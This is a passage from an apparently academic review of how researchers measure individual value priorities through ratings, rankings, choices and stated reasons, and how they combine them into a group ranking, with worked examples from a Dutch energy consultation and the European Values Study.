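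Some researchers have tried to get better ratings by adding a step before the rating task. In two experiments by mail with samples of the general population, some people rated a list of values straight away, while others picked their most and least important values before rating them all. Those who picked first used more of the scale and gave fewer values top marks. Their ratings also had more robust relations with other measures. This simple improvement suggests that ratings bunch together partly because people don't compare the values until they have to.

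### Removing each person's average

Researchers who have already collected ratings can turn them into relative scores by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Here are three people who rated three values from 1 to 6:

| | Liberty | Equality | Security | Average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1, 0, −1 |
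| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2, 0, −2 |

Ana and Ben now have identical records, whether Ana cares more about all three values or just tends to give higher marks. Centring leaves Carla's scores twice as spread out as the others', though she may just tend to use the ends of the scale. Variance normalisation would remove that difference too.

Centred scores also make poor weights. Ben's −1 for security would count against every option that makes people safer, although he never said he was against security. Dividing each rating by the person's total avoids negative numbers, but it no longer treats Ana and Ben alike. Ana's weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 and Ben's become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, so Ben seems to favour liberty more strongly than Ana. If the researchers had numbered the same six answers from 0 to 5, liberty's weight would be 0.42 for Ana and 0.50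 for Ben, widening the gap.

Researchers usually centre ratings to correct for response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing with everything (acquiescence). Schwartz also gives a theoretical reason, quoted in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016). He argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance.

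There is decent evidence that the problem is real. One example is the American parents who rated both obedience and independence highly. Borg and Bardi mention another from personality research, where the answers of people with little education matched the standard five-trait model only after researchers subtracted each person's average from their answers. In all six of Borg and Bardi's own samples, centred ratings fitted a perfect circle of values better than raw ones. In the largest sample, with 54,673 people in 29 countries, the misfit fell from 0.101 to 0.045 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The better fit supports centring only if Schwartz's circle correctly describes how values relate.

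A more direct test is to ask people to compare values and see whether the results match their centred ratings. Bilsky and colleagues did this with 1,097 people in Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel, using the 45 paired comparisons. The researchers analysed the answers together with ratings from Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Both methods supported the circle, and comparing them supported the validity of the paired scores in each country. Centring therefore does not seem to distort the general pattern. But the circle describes how values relate across a sample, and it could appear in both sets of data even if many individuals ordered their values differently in each.

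The argument against centring is that a person's average rating may reflect something real about them. He and van de Vijver followed people over time and found that response styles overlap with personality and values. They concluded that "score corrections to deal with response styles are not recommended". On this view, someone who agrees with many statements may be an agreeable person, and centring would remove some of that information from their scores.

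Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating measures how much values in general guide that person. In their largest sample, people with higher average ratings reported greater well-being. The correlations were 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, 0.22 with having a sense of direction, 0.21 with optimism, 0.17 with energy and 0.14 with good health. Centring the ratings hid some of this relationship. For instance, the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

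These correlations are small, and acquiescence could produce some of them, because a person who agrees with everything will also agree that she is optimistic. Acquiescence is less likely to explain the correlations with health and energy, which people did not rate on a scale from disagree to agree. Those two correlations were the lowest of the five. General cheerfulness could still account for all of them.

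Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2020), in *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values*, repeated the analysis with the same survey and six broader measures of well-being. They found correlations between 0.04 and 0.33, and decided not to centre their data. Their explanation was that depressed people are less likely to find any value important. If they are right, each person's average rating reflects a real difference between people. A council should probably still remove it before combining people's priorities, since few would want residents to lose influence over a budget because they are depressed, but a psychologist studying well-being has much less reason to do so.

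Centring the scores sometimes makes little difference. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel to rate how important values were to themselves and to others. They ran every analysis with both raw and centred scores and got very similar results. People who considered a value important usually thought that others cared about it less. In one American sample of 361 people, the average rating for power was 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for most other people. A council that asked residents to guess their neighbours' priorities would probably get a less flattering picture than if it asked the neighbours.

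### Whether people give the same answer twice

Lake and colleagues gave the best-worst survey to 2,875 Australians in 2017 and again in 2019. The correlation between the two years ranged from 0.42 for face (protecting one's public image) to 0.75 for protecting animals, and averaged 0.55 across the values. For personality traits, which most of the same people reported on a rating scale, the correlation averaged 0.75.

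For most values, Lake and colleagues found a much higher correlation among people who gave the value high priority than among those who gave it low priority. For wealth, the correlation was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Across all 20 values, the average at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for personality traits. Benevolence did not show this pattern, and security showed it only weakly. Both were among the most important values in the sample, and Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms keep people's answers about them steady whether or not they care personally.

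Lake and colleagues explain the greater stability of people's more important values by suggesting that people act on these values more often, which strengthens them. If respondents were instead thinking carefully about their favourites and answering the rest almost at random, they argue, stability would drop sharply below the top few values and stay low, but they mostly found a steady decline. Fewer than four in ten of the 7,453 people who took the first survey completed the last one, and those who stayed were older and less interested in achievement and power.

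The bottom of each list is therefore less reliable than the top. The Borda count gives a swap between the last two places as much effect as a swap between the first two, and Kemeny's rule counts a reversed pair equally wherever it occurs. With questionnaire data, both methods let the least stable answers influence the group's ranking as much as the most stable ones.

Stability also depends on the gap between surveys and on the type of question. Merk and colleagues retested 72 students after about 15 weeks and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.90, but the students had received written reports on their own results between the tests, which may have helped them to answer consistently. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) reports a survey experiment on liberal democracy. Respondents either rated items or compared them in pairs and said how much they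 preferred one. The comparisons took longer but gave more reliable measurements. When the list is long, researchers can shorten the task by showing each person only some of the pairs and estimating the rest.

### Whether a question means the same thing in another country

A questionnaire that is reliable within each country can still mislead researchers who compare countries. Translation is the most obvious risk. Smallenbroek and colleagues examined a Dutch version of Rokeach's survey in which "family security" was translated as "the family" and "inner harmony" was translated literally into a phrase that is uncommon in Dutch. "National security" correlated with different values in different parts of the sample, perhaps because some people read it as a question about politics. "Freedom" consistently correlated with universalist items such as equality and world peace, although Schwartz's theory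 places it with self-direction.

Researchers test for such problems with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = a + b × importance + error

Here importance is how much the person really cares about the value, b is how strongly the answer responds to it, and a is the starting level. Most values have several questions, each with its own a and b, and researchers estimate these separately for each country. They then check for three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the last:

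| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Whether the values have the same general structure |
| Metric | Also b | How values relate to each other and to other things |
| Scalar | Also a | Average importance |

Suppose people in one country are embarrassed to admit an interest in money, so they answer a question about wealth one point lower than people in another country who care about it equally, for example 4 instead of 5. A researcher could still test whether people within that country who want wealth also want excitement, because lowering everyone's answer by a point doesn't change a correlation. But the difference between the two countries' average answers would be wrong by one point.

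Hanel and colleagues report that earlier research had established the first two levels for the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey. This supports their study of how values relate to well-being in 29 countries, but it is not enough to show that one nation cares more about security than another. Comparing the share of people in each country who call something important, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do with religion, also requires the third level. Questionnaires can fail to meet even the first level. When other researchers analysed the European Social Survey's questions on well-being in 17 countries, the intended six-part division fit best in only two.

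Centring would solve the problem if people in one country answered a point lower on every question. It can't if the embarrassment affects only questions about money, because their average would barely change. It may even make matters worse. In a study by He and colleagues, centring reduced both the consistency of answers within each value and their equivalence across countries.

Even within one country, the results can depend on which questions are used to measure a value. Smallenbroek and colleagues compared three surveys of the Netherlands from 2012 and 2013. All three put benevolence first, but self-direction came second in the European Social Survey (1,321 people) and fifth in the other two (1,383 and 3,651 people). The European Social Survey has two questions on self-direction, one about creativity and one about being free and making one's own decisions, and the second raised the score.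 The self-direction scores in the other surveys included a question on creativity but none on freedom.

Tests of equivalence compare groups, usually countries, so a nation can pass all three while two neighbours mean different things by security.

### Recovering strength from forced choices

Ratings can be compared between people but are distorted by response styles. Rankings avoid most response styles but record only relative importance. Merk and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both. Their questionnaire has 20 blocks of seven statements about work. Each statement in a block expresses a different set of values, and people rank the seven. They fitted a statistical model, based on an idea of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to the answers of 1,217 German professionals and students.

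The model assumes that each statement has a certain appeal to each person, and that people rank the statements by their appeal:

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢ · η + εᵢ

In this formula, tᵢ is the appeal of statement i to a given person, and μᵢ is its appeal to people in general. The term η is the person's commitment to the value behind the statement, λᵢ is how strongly the statement expresses that value, and εᵢ is random variation. A computer searches for the commitments that best explain everybody's rankings.

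We can sometimes learn how much people care in total from rankings alone, but not in the simplest case. Suppose Ana's commitment to liberty is 3 and to equality is 2, while Ben's are 2 and 1. If λ is 1 for both statements and μ is 0, the liberty statement leads by one point for each of them, so they will tend to give the same ranking. If the liberty statement is stronger, with a λ of 2, it leads by 6 − 2 = 4 points for Ana and by 4 − 1 = 3 for Ben, so Ana will rank it first slightly more often. The difference between them is larger if the liberty statement has a λ of 1 and the other statement is hostile to equality, with a λ of −1. The liberty statement then leads by 3 + 2 = 5 points for Ana and by 2 + 1 = 3 for Ben.

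Mixing friendly and hostile statements within a block would therefore give the most information about overall levels, but Merk and colleagues avoided it because people find mixed blocks harder to answer. They acknowledge that their design makes absolute levels harder to recover, especially for values that tend to go together.

The model loosened the constraints of ranking. The average correlation between the seven scores was −0.09, compared with the −0.17 that ordinary scoring of ranks would impose. Each person's average across the seven scores, which is almost identical for everyone under ordinary scoring, ranged from −0.80 to 0.85. The order of the seven hardly changed for most people. The median correlation between the two methods was 0.96, but one person's correlation was as low as 0.29.

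Merk and colleagues conclude that the scores allow comparisons between people. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Scores that vary more freely are not necessarily correct, and there was no independent measure of how much these people cared about their values. In another sample, of 402 employees, research staff scored higher on the values of understanding than sales or personnel staff, as predicted, but the same difference could appear if the scores showed only relative importance.

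The model also needs a unit, which it gets from the random variation by assuming that this variation is equally large for everyone. A person who answers carelessly will therefore appear to have weaker commitments than one who answers consistently. Edgeworth's proposal to use the smallest noticeable difference as a unit has the same drawback.

Questionnaires are much better at establishing the order of one person's values than at comparing how strongly two people hold the same value. If Ana puts liberty first in a ranking, repeatedly picks it as most important in best-worst sets and does the same two years later, there is little doubt that it matters more to her than the other values on the list. Researchers can also say with some confidence that she places liberty higher among her values than Ben does among his. To conclude that she cares more about liberty than Ben does, they must also assume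 either that the two use the rating scale in the same way or that their choices are equally noisy. Answers to a values questionnaire are not enough on their own to check that assumption.

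## Estimation studies: inferring priorities from choices and stated reasons

Researchers can infer how people rank their values from the choices they make or the reasons they give, instead of asking them directly. This is difficult because a choice depends on both priorities and interpretation, and the researcher sees only the choice.

### The consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for future energy policy, partly to avoid the public resistance that earlier projects had met. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes the consultation. Policymakers drew up six policies with a panel of 45 citizens. Each of the 1,376 participants had 100 points to divide among the policies and could write a reason for each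 policy they gave points to. In all, 876 participants wrote 3,229 reasons.

Four annotators marked the words in these reasons that related to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The annotators had recorded these values 2,098 times in total, so at least a third of the reasons mentioned none of them. The results could not show that a resident cared most about one of the other 13 values.

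The researchers counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mentioned it.

| Policy | Average points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature |
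| Storage, as the "battery of the Netherlands" | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, self-determination |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation |

### From points to a ranking

The method comes from *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, by Siebert, Liscio and colleagues. It first scores each value by adding up the points a resident gave to the policies that value bears on. In the published example, a resident gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, in table order. Cost-effectiveness bears on all six and scores 100. Nature scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90, leadership and cooperation each score 30 + 40 + 10 = 80, and self-determination scores 30 + 40 = 70.

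Leadership and cooperation are tied. If at least one of the resident's reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, the method breaks the tie in favour of cooperation. The final ranking is then cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation, leadership and self-determination.

Without the stated reasons, the table largely determines the ranking before anyone answers. Cost-effectiveness always scores 100, so no value can rank above it. Cooperation is relevant to every policy that leadership is relevant to, so it can never score lower than leadership. Likewise, nature can never score lower than self-determination. Of the 120 strict rankings of five values, the points can produce only five. A resident who put all 100 points on the municipality taking the lead would get a five-way tie, even if she cared only about leadership.

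The yes-or-no entries also hide large differences. Annotators found leadership 349 times in the reasons for the municipality taking the lead and 40 times in the reasons for inhabitants doing it themselves, yet both policies count fully towards leadership. Cooperation came up 17 times in the reasons for large-scale generation, just short of the threshold. If the threshold were 17, cooperation would score 100 instead of 80 for the resident in the example and tie for first place.

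### When reasons and points conflict

Siebert and colleagues use each resident's reasons to correct the table for that resident. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who values online privacy may still share a photo from a conference because recognition matters more to her that day. But if privacy never enters her thinking about what to share, she probably doesn't value it. On this view, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the reasons for it.

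One correction deals with conflicting reasons. Suppose the resident in the example supports the municipality taking the lead because somebody has to take charge, and also supports inhabitants doing it themselves because people should decide for themselves. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. The method then counts each value only for the policy she connected it with, so it removes self-determination from the municipality's policy and leadership from the inhabitants' policy.

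The other correction deals with reasons that conflict with the ranking. If a resident's reason for a policy mentions one value, but a value she never mentions ranks higher, the method stops counting the unmentioned value for that policy. If the resident gives no other reasons, her scores change like this:

| Value | Points alone | After correcting for conflicting reasons | After also correcting the ranking |
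|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Leadership | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 40 | 40 |

Two short reasons have moved self-determination from last place to joint first. The tie with leadership remains, because she mentioned both.

Most of this change comes from what the resident left out. The method removes cost-effectiveness from the two policies that received 70 of her points, although she never wrote that cost was unimportant. That would be fair if people listed every value behind a choice, but someone filling in a box on a website is more likely to give the reason that seems most specific to the policy and leave out the obvious ones. Some psychologists also argue that people judge by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are trying only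 to support public deliberation, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions.

The corrections can also leave out a reason that a resident did write. Suppose she supports storage because it would bring people together. The starting table doesn't connect cooperation with storage, and the corrections in the version by Liscio and colleagues only remove connections, so her points for storage wouldn't count toward cooperation. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a version that adds the missing connection, which seems more faithful to her answer.

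### Checking the estimates against human judges

Two people who knew the consultation read residents' points and reasons, without learning how the methods worked. They judged which of two values mattered more to the resident, or whether the two mattered equally. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both judges answered the same 269 comparisons but agreed on only 122, or 45 per cent. Their kappa score was 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

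On those 122 comparisons, the full method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. (Siebert and colleagues reported 3.31 times in the original study, which used a slightly different table.) Counting how often each resident mentioned each value did almost as well as the full method.

This result gives the method only limited support. The points alone were a weak baseline because they put cost-effectiveness first for everybody. The researchers also drew the pairs from cases where their methods disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often the method is right about a typical pair. The judges read the same reasons that the method relies on. No one asked the residents whether the rankings were correct, although Liscio and colleagues say that would be the best test.

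The average rankings depend heavily on the type of evidence used. Leadership comes last when the researchers use only points, first when they use only reasons, and fourth when they combine the two. Estimates from reasons alone and from the combination match the judges about equally well, so the check cannot settle whether leadership was the residents' top value or close to the bottom. Lera-Leri and colleagues used estimates of this kind to compute a consensus for the municipality, and any errors in those estimates carry over into it.

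Labelling thousands of reasons by hand is slow, so Liscio and colleagues also trained a Dutch language model to recognise the five values. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.64 out of 1. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on human labels by an average of 1.88 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 20 (completely reversed), though the model had trained on the same reasons. Rankings from points alone and from reasons alone differed by 8.0, so the choice between points and reasons changed the rankings much more than the model's mistakes did.

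Liscio and colleagues hoped to improve the model by asking residents to correct it, starting with those whose points and reasons conflicted most. In a simulation using the existing labels, this worked no better than picking residents at random. The method tended to pick people who had written very little, because their reasons gave rankings full of ties, which looked very different from the rankings based on their points.

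### Learning meanings, weights and groups together

The Dutch researchers began with a table showing which values bear on which policies. In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the equivalent of this table, along with the weights people give to values, from comparisons between two options. It also sorts people into groups, fitting one set of weights to the choices of each group. Members of a group need not have met, unlike those of a group formed by negotiated agreement.

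The algorithm scores every option on every value. To turn scores into predicted choices, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option a to option b is

P(a over b) = exp(S(a)) / (exp(S(a)) + exp(S(b)))

where S is an option's score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The same formula applies to a single value, such as which of two trips is more comfortable, and to the weighted total that predicts which trip someone will choose.

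Three measures define a good solution. Coherence is the share of people's statements about single values that the learned scores reproduce. Representativeness is the share of each person's choices that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently. Among the solutions with the highest coherence, the aim is to maximise

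conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The algorithm searches for groups that fit their members well and differ from one another. It puts each person in the group that fits them best, adjusts the scores and weights, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid settling too early on a poor solution.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. With a single set of weights for everyone, the algorithm reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices. With three groups, it reproduced 84.5 per cent. Averaged over ten runs, the groups looked like this:

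| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The best evidence that the groups are real is that they differ in trip purpose, which the algorithm did not use. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that put time first, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the group that put cost first, twice their share of the sample, although that is only about six people.

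The number of groups is less well founded. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, and two groups scored best on its own measure. The researchers chose three because two groups reproduced only 81.5 per cent of choices, barely more than a single group did.

### What the train data cannot settle

None of the travellers said anything about values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a cheaper route as more cost-efficient, a faster one as more time-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. In the 28 per cent of comparisons where these two signs of comfort conflicted, the algorithm determined which route was more comfortable.

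With one set of weights for everybody, comfort received a weight of 0.99, and time and cost received almost none. Train travellers are unlikely to ignore price. The algorithm computed comfort from all four features of a route, including cost and travel time, so it could treat a cheap or fast route as comfortable whenever that helped to predict a choice. The weight of 0.99 may therefore reflect this broader meaning of comfort as much as any preference for comfort itself.

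Loosening the definitions further changed the weights again, although the travellers' choices were the same. When the algorithm no longer had to prioritise the researchers' definitions, it gave weights of 0.15 to time, 0.35 to cost and 0.50 to comfort, and reproduced 89.5 per cent of choices. With three groups, no group put time first any more.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted a single formula with the same network design but no values or groups, and it reproduced 96.4 per cent of choices. They conclude that people's choices are too complex for a weighted sum of a few simple values. The formula may instead have partly memorised the data, since each traveller compared different trips. Either way, a good fit alone does not show that the population contains three kinds of traveller.

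### One choice, several explanations

Suppose three residents choose between a solar park and a wind farm. They care about sustainability and low cost. On each of these values, every resident scores the better option 0.7 and the other 0.3.

| | Weight on sustainability | Weight on low cost | More sustainable | Cheaper | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | Solar | Wind | Solar |
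| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wind | Solar | Solar |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.4 | Wind | Solar | Wind |

Ana's preferred option scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 and the other scores 0.46. Ben's and Carla's preferred options also score 0.54 against 0.46. Ana and Ben make the same choice despite having opposite priorities, while Ana and Carla have the same priorities but choose differently. A researcher who assumed that everyone saw the options as Ana does would wrongly conclude that Ben puts sustainability first and that Carla puts cost first.

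The researcher needs to ask each resident about each value separately, such as which option is more sustainable and which is cheaper. More choices between solar and wind would not help. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this approach into a new algorithm for sequences of decisions, such as a car's whole journey. Each person compares two sequences on every value and then says which one they prefer overall, so with three values they give four answers per comparison.

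So far the new algorithm has learned only from simulated people. One test used 15 simulated firefighters, who gave five different sets of weights to professionalism and saving lives at all costs. The other used 28 simulated people, who gave 14 different sets of weights to achievement, safety and comfort when judging a car's journeys. On new comparisons, the algorithm predicted overall preferences correctly 96.8 per cent of the time for the firefighters and 90.8 per cent for the car, compared with 91.5 and 77.1 per cent for the 2025 algorithm.

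The algorithm was less good at finding the groups. It usually found four of the firefighters' five sets of weights, and for the car it found between four and six groups instead of 14. Some of the 14 may have been similar enough to merge without much loss, but a city that used the algorithm to look for minorities could miss some.

Asking about each value separately shows which option people think is better on that value, but not by how much. As with the two car routes, a smaller difference with a larger weight leads to the same choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who study learning from behaviour, note the general problem that many reward functions, which score each action, can explain the same behaviour.

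The size of the differences between scores can even decide whether any weights fit a person's preferences, when the order of the options on each value stays the same. In an example from the 2025 study, a person prefers option 1 to option 2 and option 2 to option 3. Option 1 scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and option 2 scores the reverse. If option 3 scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce her preferences, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If option 3 scores 0.3 on the first value and 0.7 on the second, no weights fit, because preferring option 1 to option 2 requires more weight on the first value and preferring option 2 to option 3 requires more weight on the second.

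To learn how large the differences between options are, researchers could ask people to rate the options on a scale with fixed reference points, such as a particular coal plant at 0 and a particular wind farm at 1. This helps only if people see the reference points in the same way. Written reasons also help, because residents use their own words to connect a value to an option. If Ben writes that he chose solar because it is cheaper, he shows how he views its cost and gives some evidence of his priorities.

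### The assumption of a shared meaning

All the learning studies assume that people largely agree on what each value means. The 2026 study presents this agreement as necessary for comparing value systems, and gives medicine as a field where it exists. If Ana judges sustainability by carbon emissions and Ben judges it by the landscape, their weights on sustainability don't show which of them cares more about emissions or about the landscape.

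Measuring coherence is one way to test the assumption. If people disagree about which options are more sustainable, no single set of scores can reproduce all their answers, and coherence will fall. The train study reported perfect coherence, but the researchers had written the answers themselves, and the simulated people in the 2026 study all had the same meanings built in. Neither study shows how much real people agree. The surveys by Hanel and colleagues give reason for caution, because people in the same country often gave different examples of a value.

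The Dutch method allows for more disagreement because each resident gets their own table, but the labels are still broad. The description of "nature and landscape" covers both the environment and the view of the horizon, so one resident could support wind turbines for the sake of the environment while another opposes them because they spoil the view. Comparing where the two residents rank "nature and landscape" would hide this disagreement.

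The municipality could have collected some of the missing information by asking each resident to fill in the table. Six policies and five values make 30 yes-or-no questions, which is a lot for an online consultation but fewer than the 45 paired comparisons in some values surveys. The researchers would then have known whether a resident thought storage served self-determination, instead of inferring it from 20 other people's reasons. They would also have had to ask whether each resident took "nature" to mean the climate or the view.

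## Calculations on survey data: one value system for the whole group

After researchers record or estimate each person's value system, they have to combine them into one. In 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of only one published method for this. Lera-Leri and colleagues developed it and tried it on the Dutch energy consultation and on a survey of 34 European countries. It finds the value system closest to everybody's, and a number called p determines what "closest" means.

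### The distance rule

If person i ranks value j first, Rᵢ[j] is 1. If she ranks it second, Rᵢ[j] is 2, and so on. The group's place for the same value is Rₛ[j]. The method chooses the group's places to make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Rᵢ[j] − Rₛ[j]|ᵖ

The part between the bars is the gap between the place a person gives a value and the place the group gives it. The person's influence is wᵢ, which is 1 if everyone counts equally. The published formula also takes the p-th root of the total, but this doesn't change which group places make the total smallest. The group's places don't have to be whole numbers, so a value can end up in place 2.5.

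We can picture the places as points on a line, with each person pulling the group's point towards their own. Differentiating the total shows that each person's pull is proportional to wᵢ times the (p − 1)th power of the gap between the two points. The group's point settles where the pulls from either side balance.

At p = 1, people with equal influence pull equally hard, however far away they are, so the point settles at the median, with as many people on one side as on the other. At p = 2, the pull is proportional to the gap, and the point settles at the mean. At p = 3, someone twice as far away pulls four times as hard. As p rises, the furthest people increasingly determine the result, and at p = ∞ the method makes the largest gap as small as possible. Influence then stops mattering, because at a high enough p a larger gap outweighs any difference in wᵢ.

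Three of the five people from the beginning rank liberty first, equality second and security third. The other two rank equality first, security second and liberty third. Liberty's places are therefore 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, equality's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and security's are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2.

| | Liberty | Equality | Security | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (medians) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Liberty |
| p = 2 (means) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Equality |
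| p = 3 | 1.90 | 1.55 | 2.55 | Equality |
| Very high p (midpoints) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Equality |

Equality overtakes liberty at a p of about 1.58. For complete rankings, the means always give the same order as the Borda count, so at p = 2 the order of two values can depend on which other values are on the list.

At p = ∞ itself there are many answers. Liberty has to be in place 2, which leaves everyone a gap of 1. Equality can then be anywhere from place 1 to place 2, and security anywhere from place 2 to place 3, without creating a larger gap. One of these answers puts all three values in place 2, so equality ties with security even though all five people rank equality higher.

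### The Dutch ranking

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the rule to 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, using rankings estimated from the residents' points and reasons. Everyone had the same influence. These are the group's places for the five values:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
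| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers counted values as tied if their places differed by no more than 0.05. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore tie for first at p = 1. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness leads, nature comes second and the other three tie. At p = ∞ all five tie.

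The tie at p = 1 is not strong evidence that residents cared equally about cost and nature. The median of an odd number of whole-number places is always a whole number, so two medians can easily be equal even when the means differ. The difference of 0.39 at p = 2 is too large to be chance in a sample of 795, but it could come from the estimation method, which gave cost-effectiveness an advantage by initially linking it to all six policies.

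The municipality can learn almost nothing from the tie at p = ∞. If one resident ranks a value first and another ranks it fifth, the midpoint is 3, however everybody else ranks it. Five residents with suitably different rankings could produce the whole bottom row of the table by themselves. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest gap between any resident and the group from 3 places to 2 and raises the average gap by only 8 per cent, but the municipality loses all its information about which values matter more.

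### The Dutch interpretation

The researchers combined the residents' interpretations separately, using the same rule. Each resident's table of values and policies had 30 cells, each containing 1 if the value was relevant to the policy and 0 if it was not. At p = 2, each cell of the group's table holds the share of residents with a 1. For 45.2 per cent of residents, leadership was relevant to the municipality taking the lead. For 39.6 per cent, self-determination was relevant to inhabitants doing it themselves, and for 34.9 per cent, nature was relevant to large-scale generation in a few places. No other cell reached 18 per cent.

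At p = 1 every cell in the table becomes 0, because the median of a set of ones and zeros is the majority value, and no cell had a majority of ones. At p = ∞ every cell becomes 0.5, because for each pairing at least one resident had a 1 and at least one had a 0. Neither table can help anyone choose a policy, since an additive score with weights that sum to 1 would give every policy 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

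Values of p in between do distinguish the policies, but a high p makes rare opinions look common. If a share s of residents have a 1, the group's entry x satisfies

x / (1 − x) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(p − 1))

About three residents in the sample connected leadership with becoming a major energy supplier. At p = 10, their cell rises to 0.35, while the cell that 45 per cent of residents supported rises only to 0.49.

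The zeros also reflect how sparse the data were. On average, a resident's table had fewer than three ones in its 30 cells, because the estimation method removed many connections that residents hadn't mentioned. At p = 1, the rule counts not mentioning a connection as a vote against it.

### Thirty-four countries

Using data from the European Values Study, Lera-Leri and colleagues treated each country as a single participant with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of respondents who called religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. A combined result above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness.

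| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness leads at p = 1 and narrowly at p = 2, and religiosity leads from p = 3 onward. Lera-Leri and colleagues said in their first paper, from 2022, that they wanted only to illustrate the method with a simplified example, not to offer realistic insights about European values. The example illustrates the method well, including some features they didn't discuss.

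At p = ∞, the result is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, (0.22 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.58. These two countries have about 15 million of the 687 million people covered. At p = 1 with population weights, the result is Austria's figure, because Austria is the weighted median when the countries are ordered by religiosity.

With equal weights, the answer at p = 1 is not unique. The two middle countries of the 34 are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them gives the same total distance. The published figure of 0.504, which the software happened to return, puts religiosity first, but 0.49 would have been an equally good answer and put permissiveness first.

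The same problem explains why the 2022 and 2024 papers give different figures for divorce. The researchers also combined each country's judgements of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents, on a scale from −1 to 1. At p = ∞, the non-religious group's acceptance of divorce is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper. Both figures are valid because the largest gap in the table comes from non-religious people's views on homosexual parents, which range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, and any figure for divorce between about −0.01 and 0.32 produces no larger gap.

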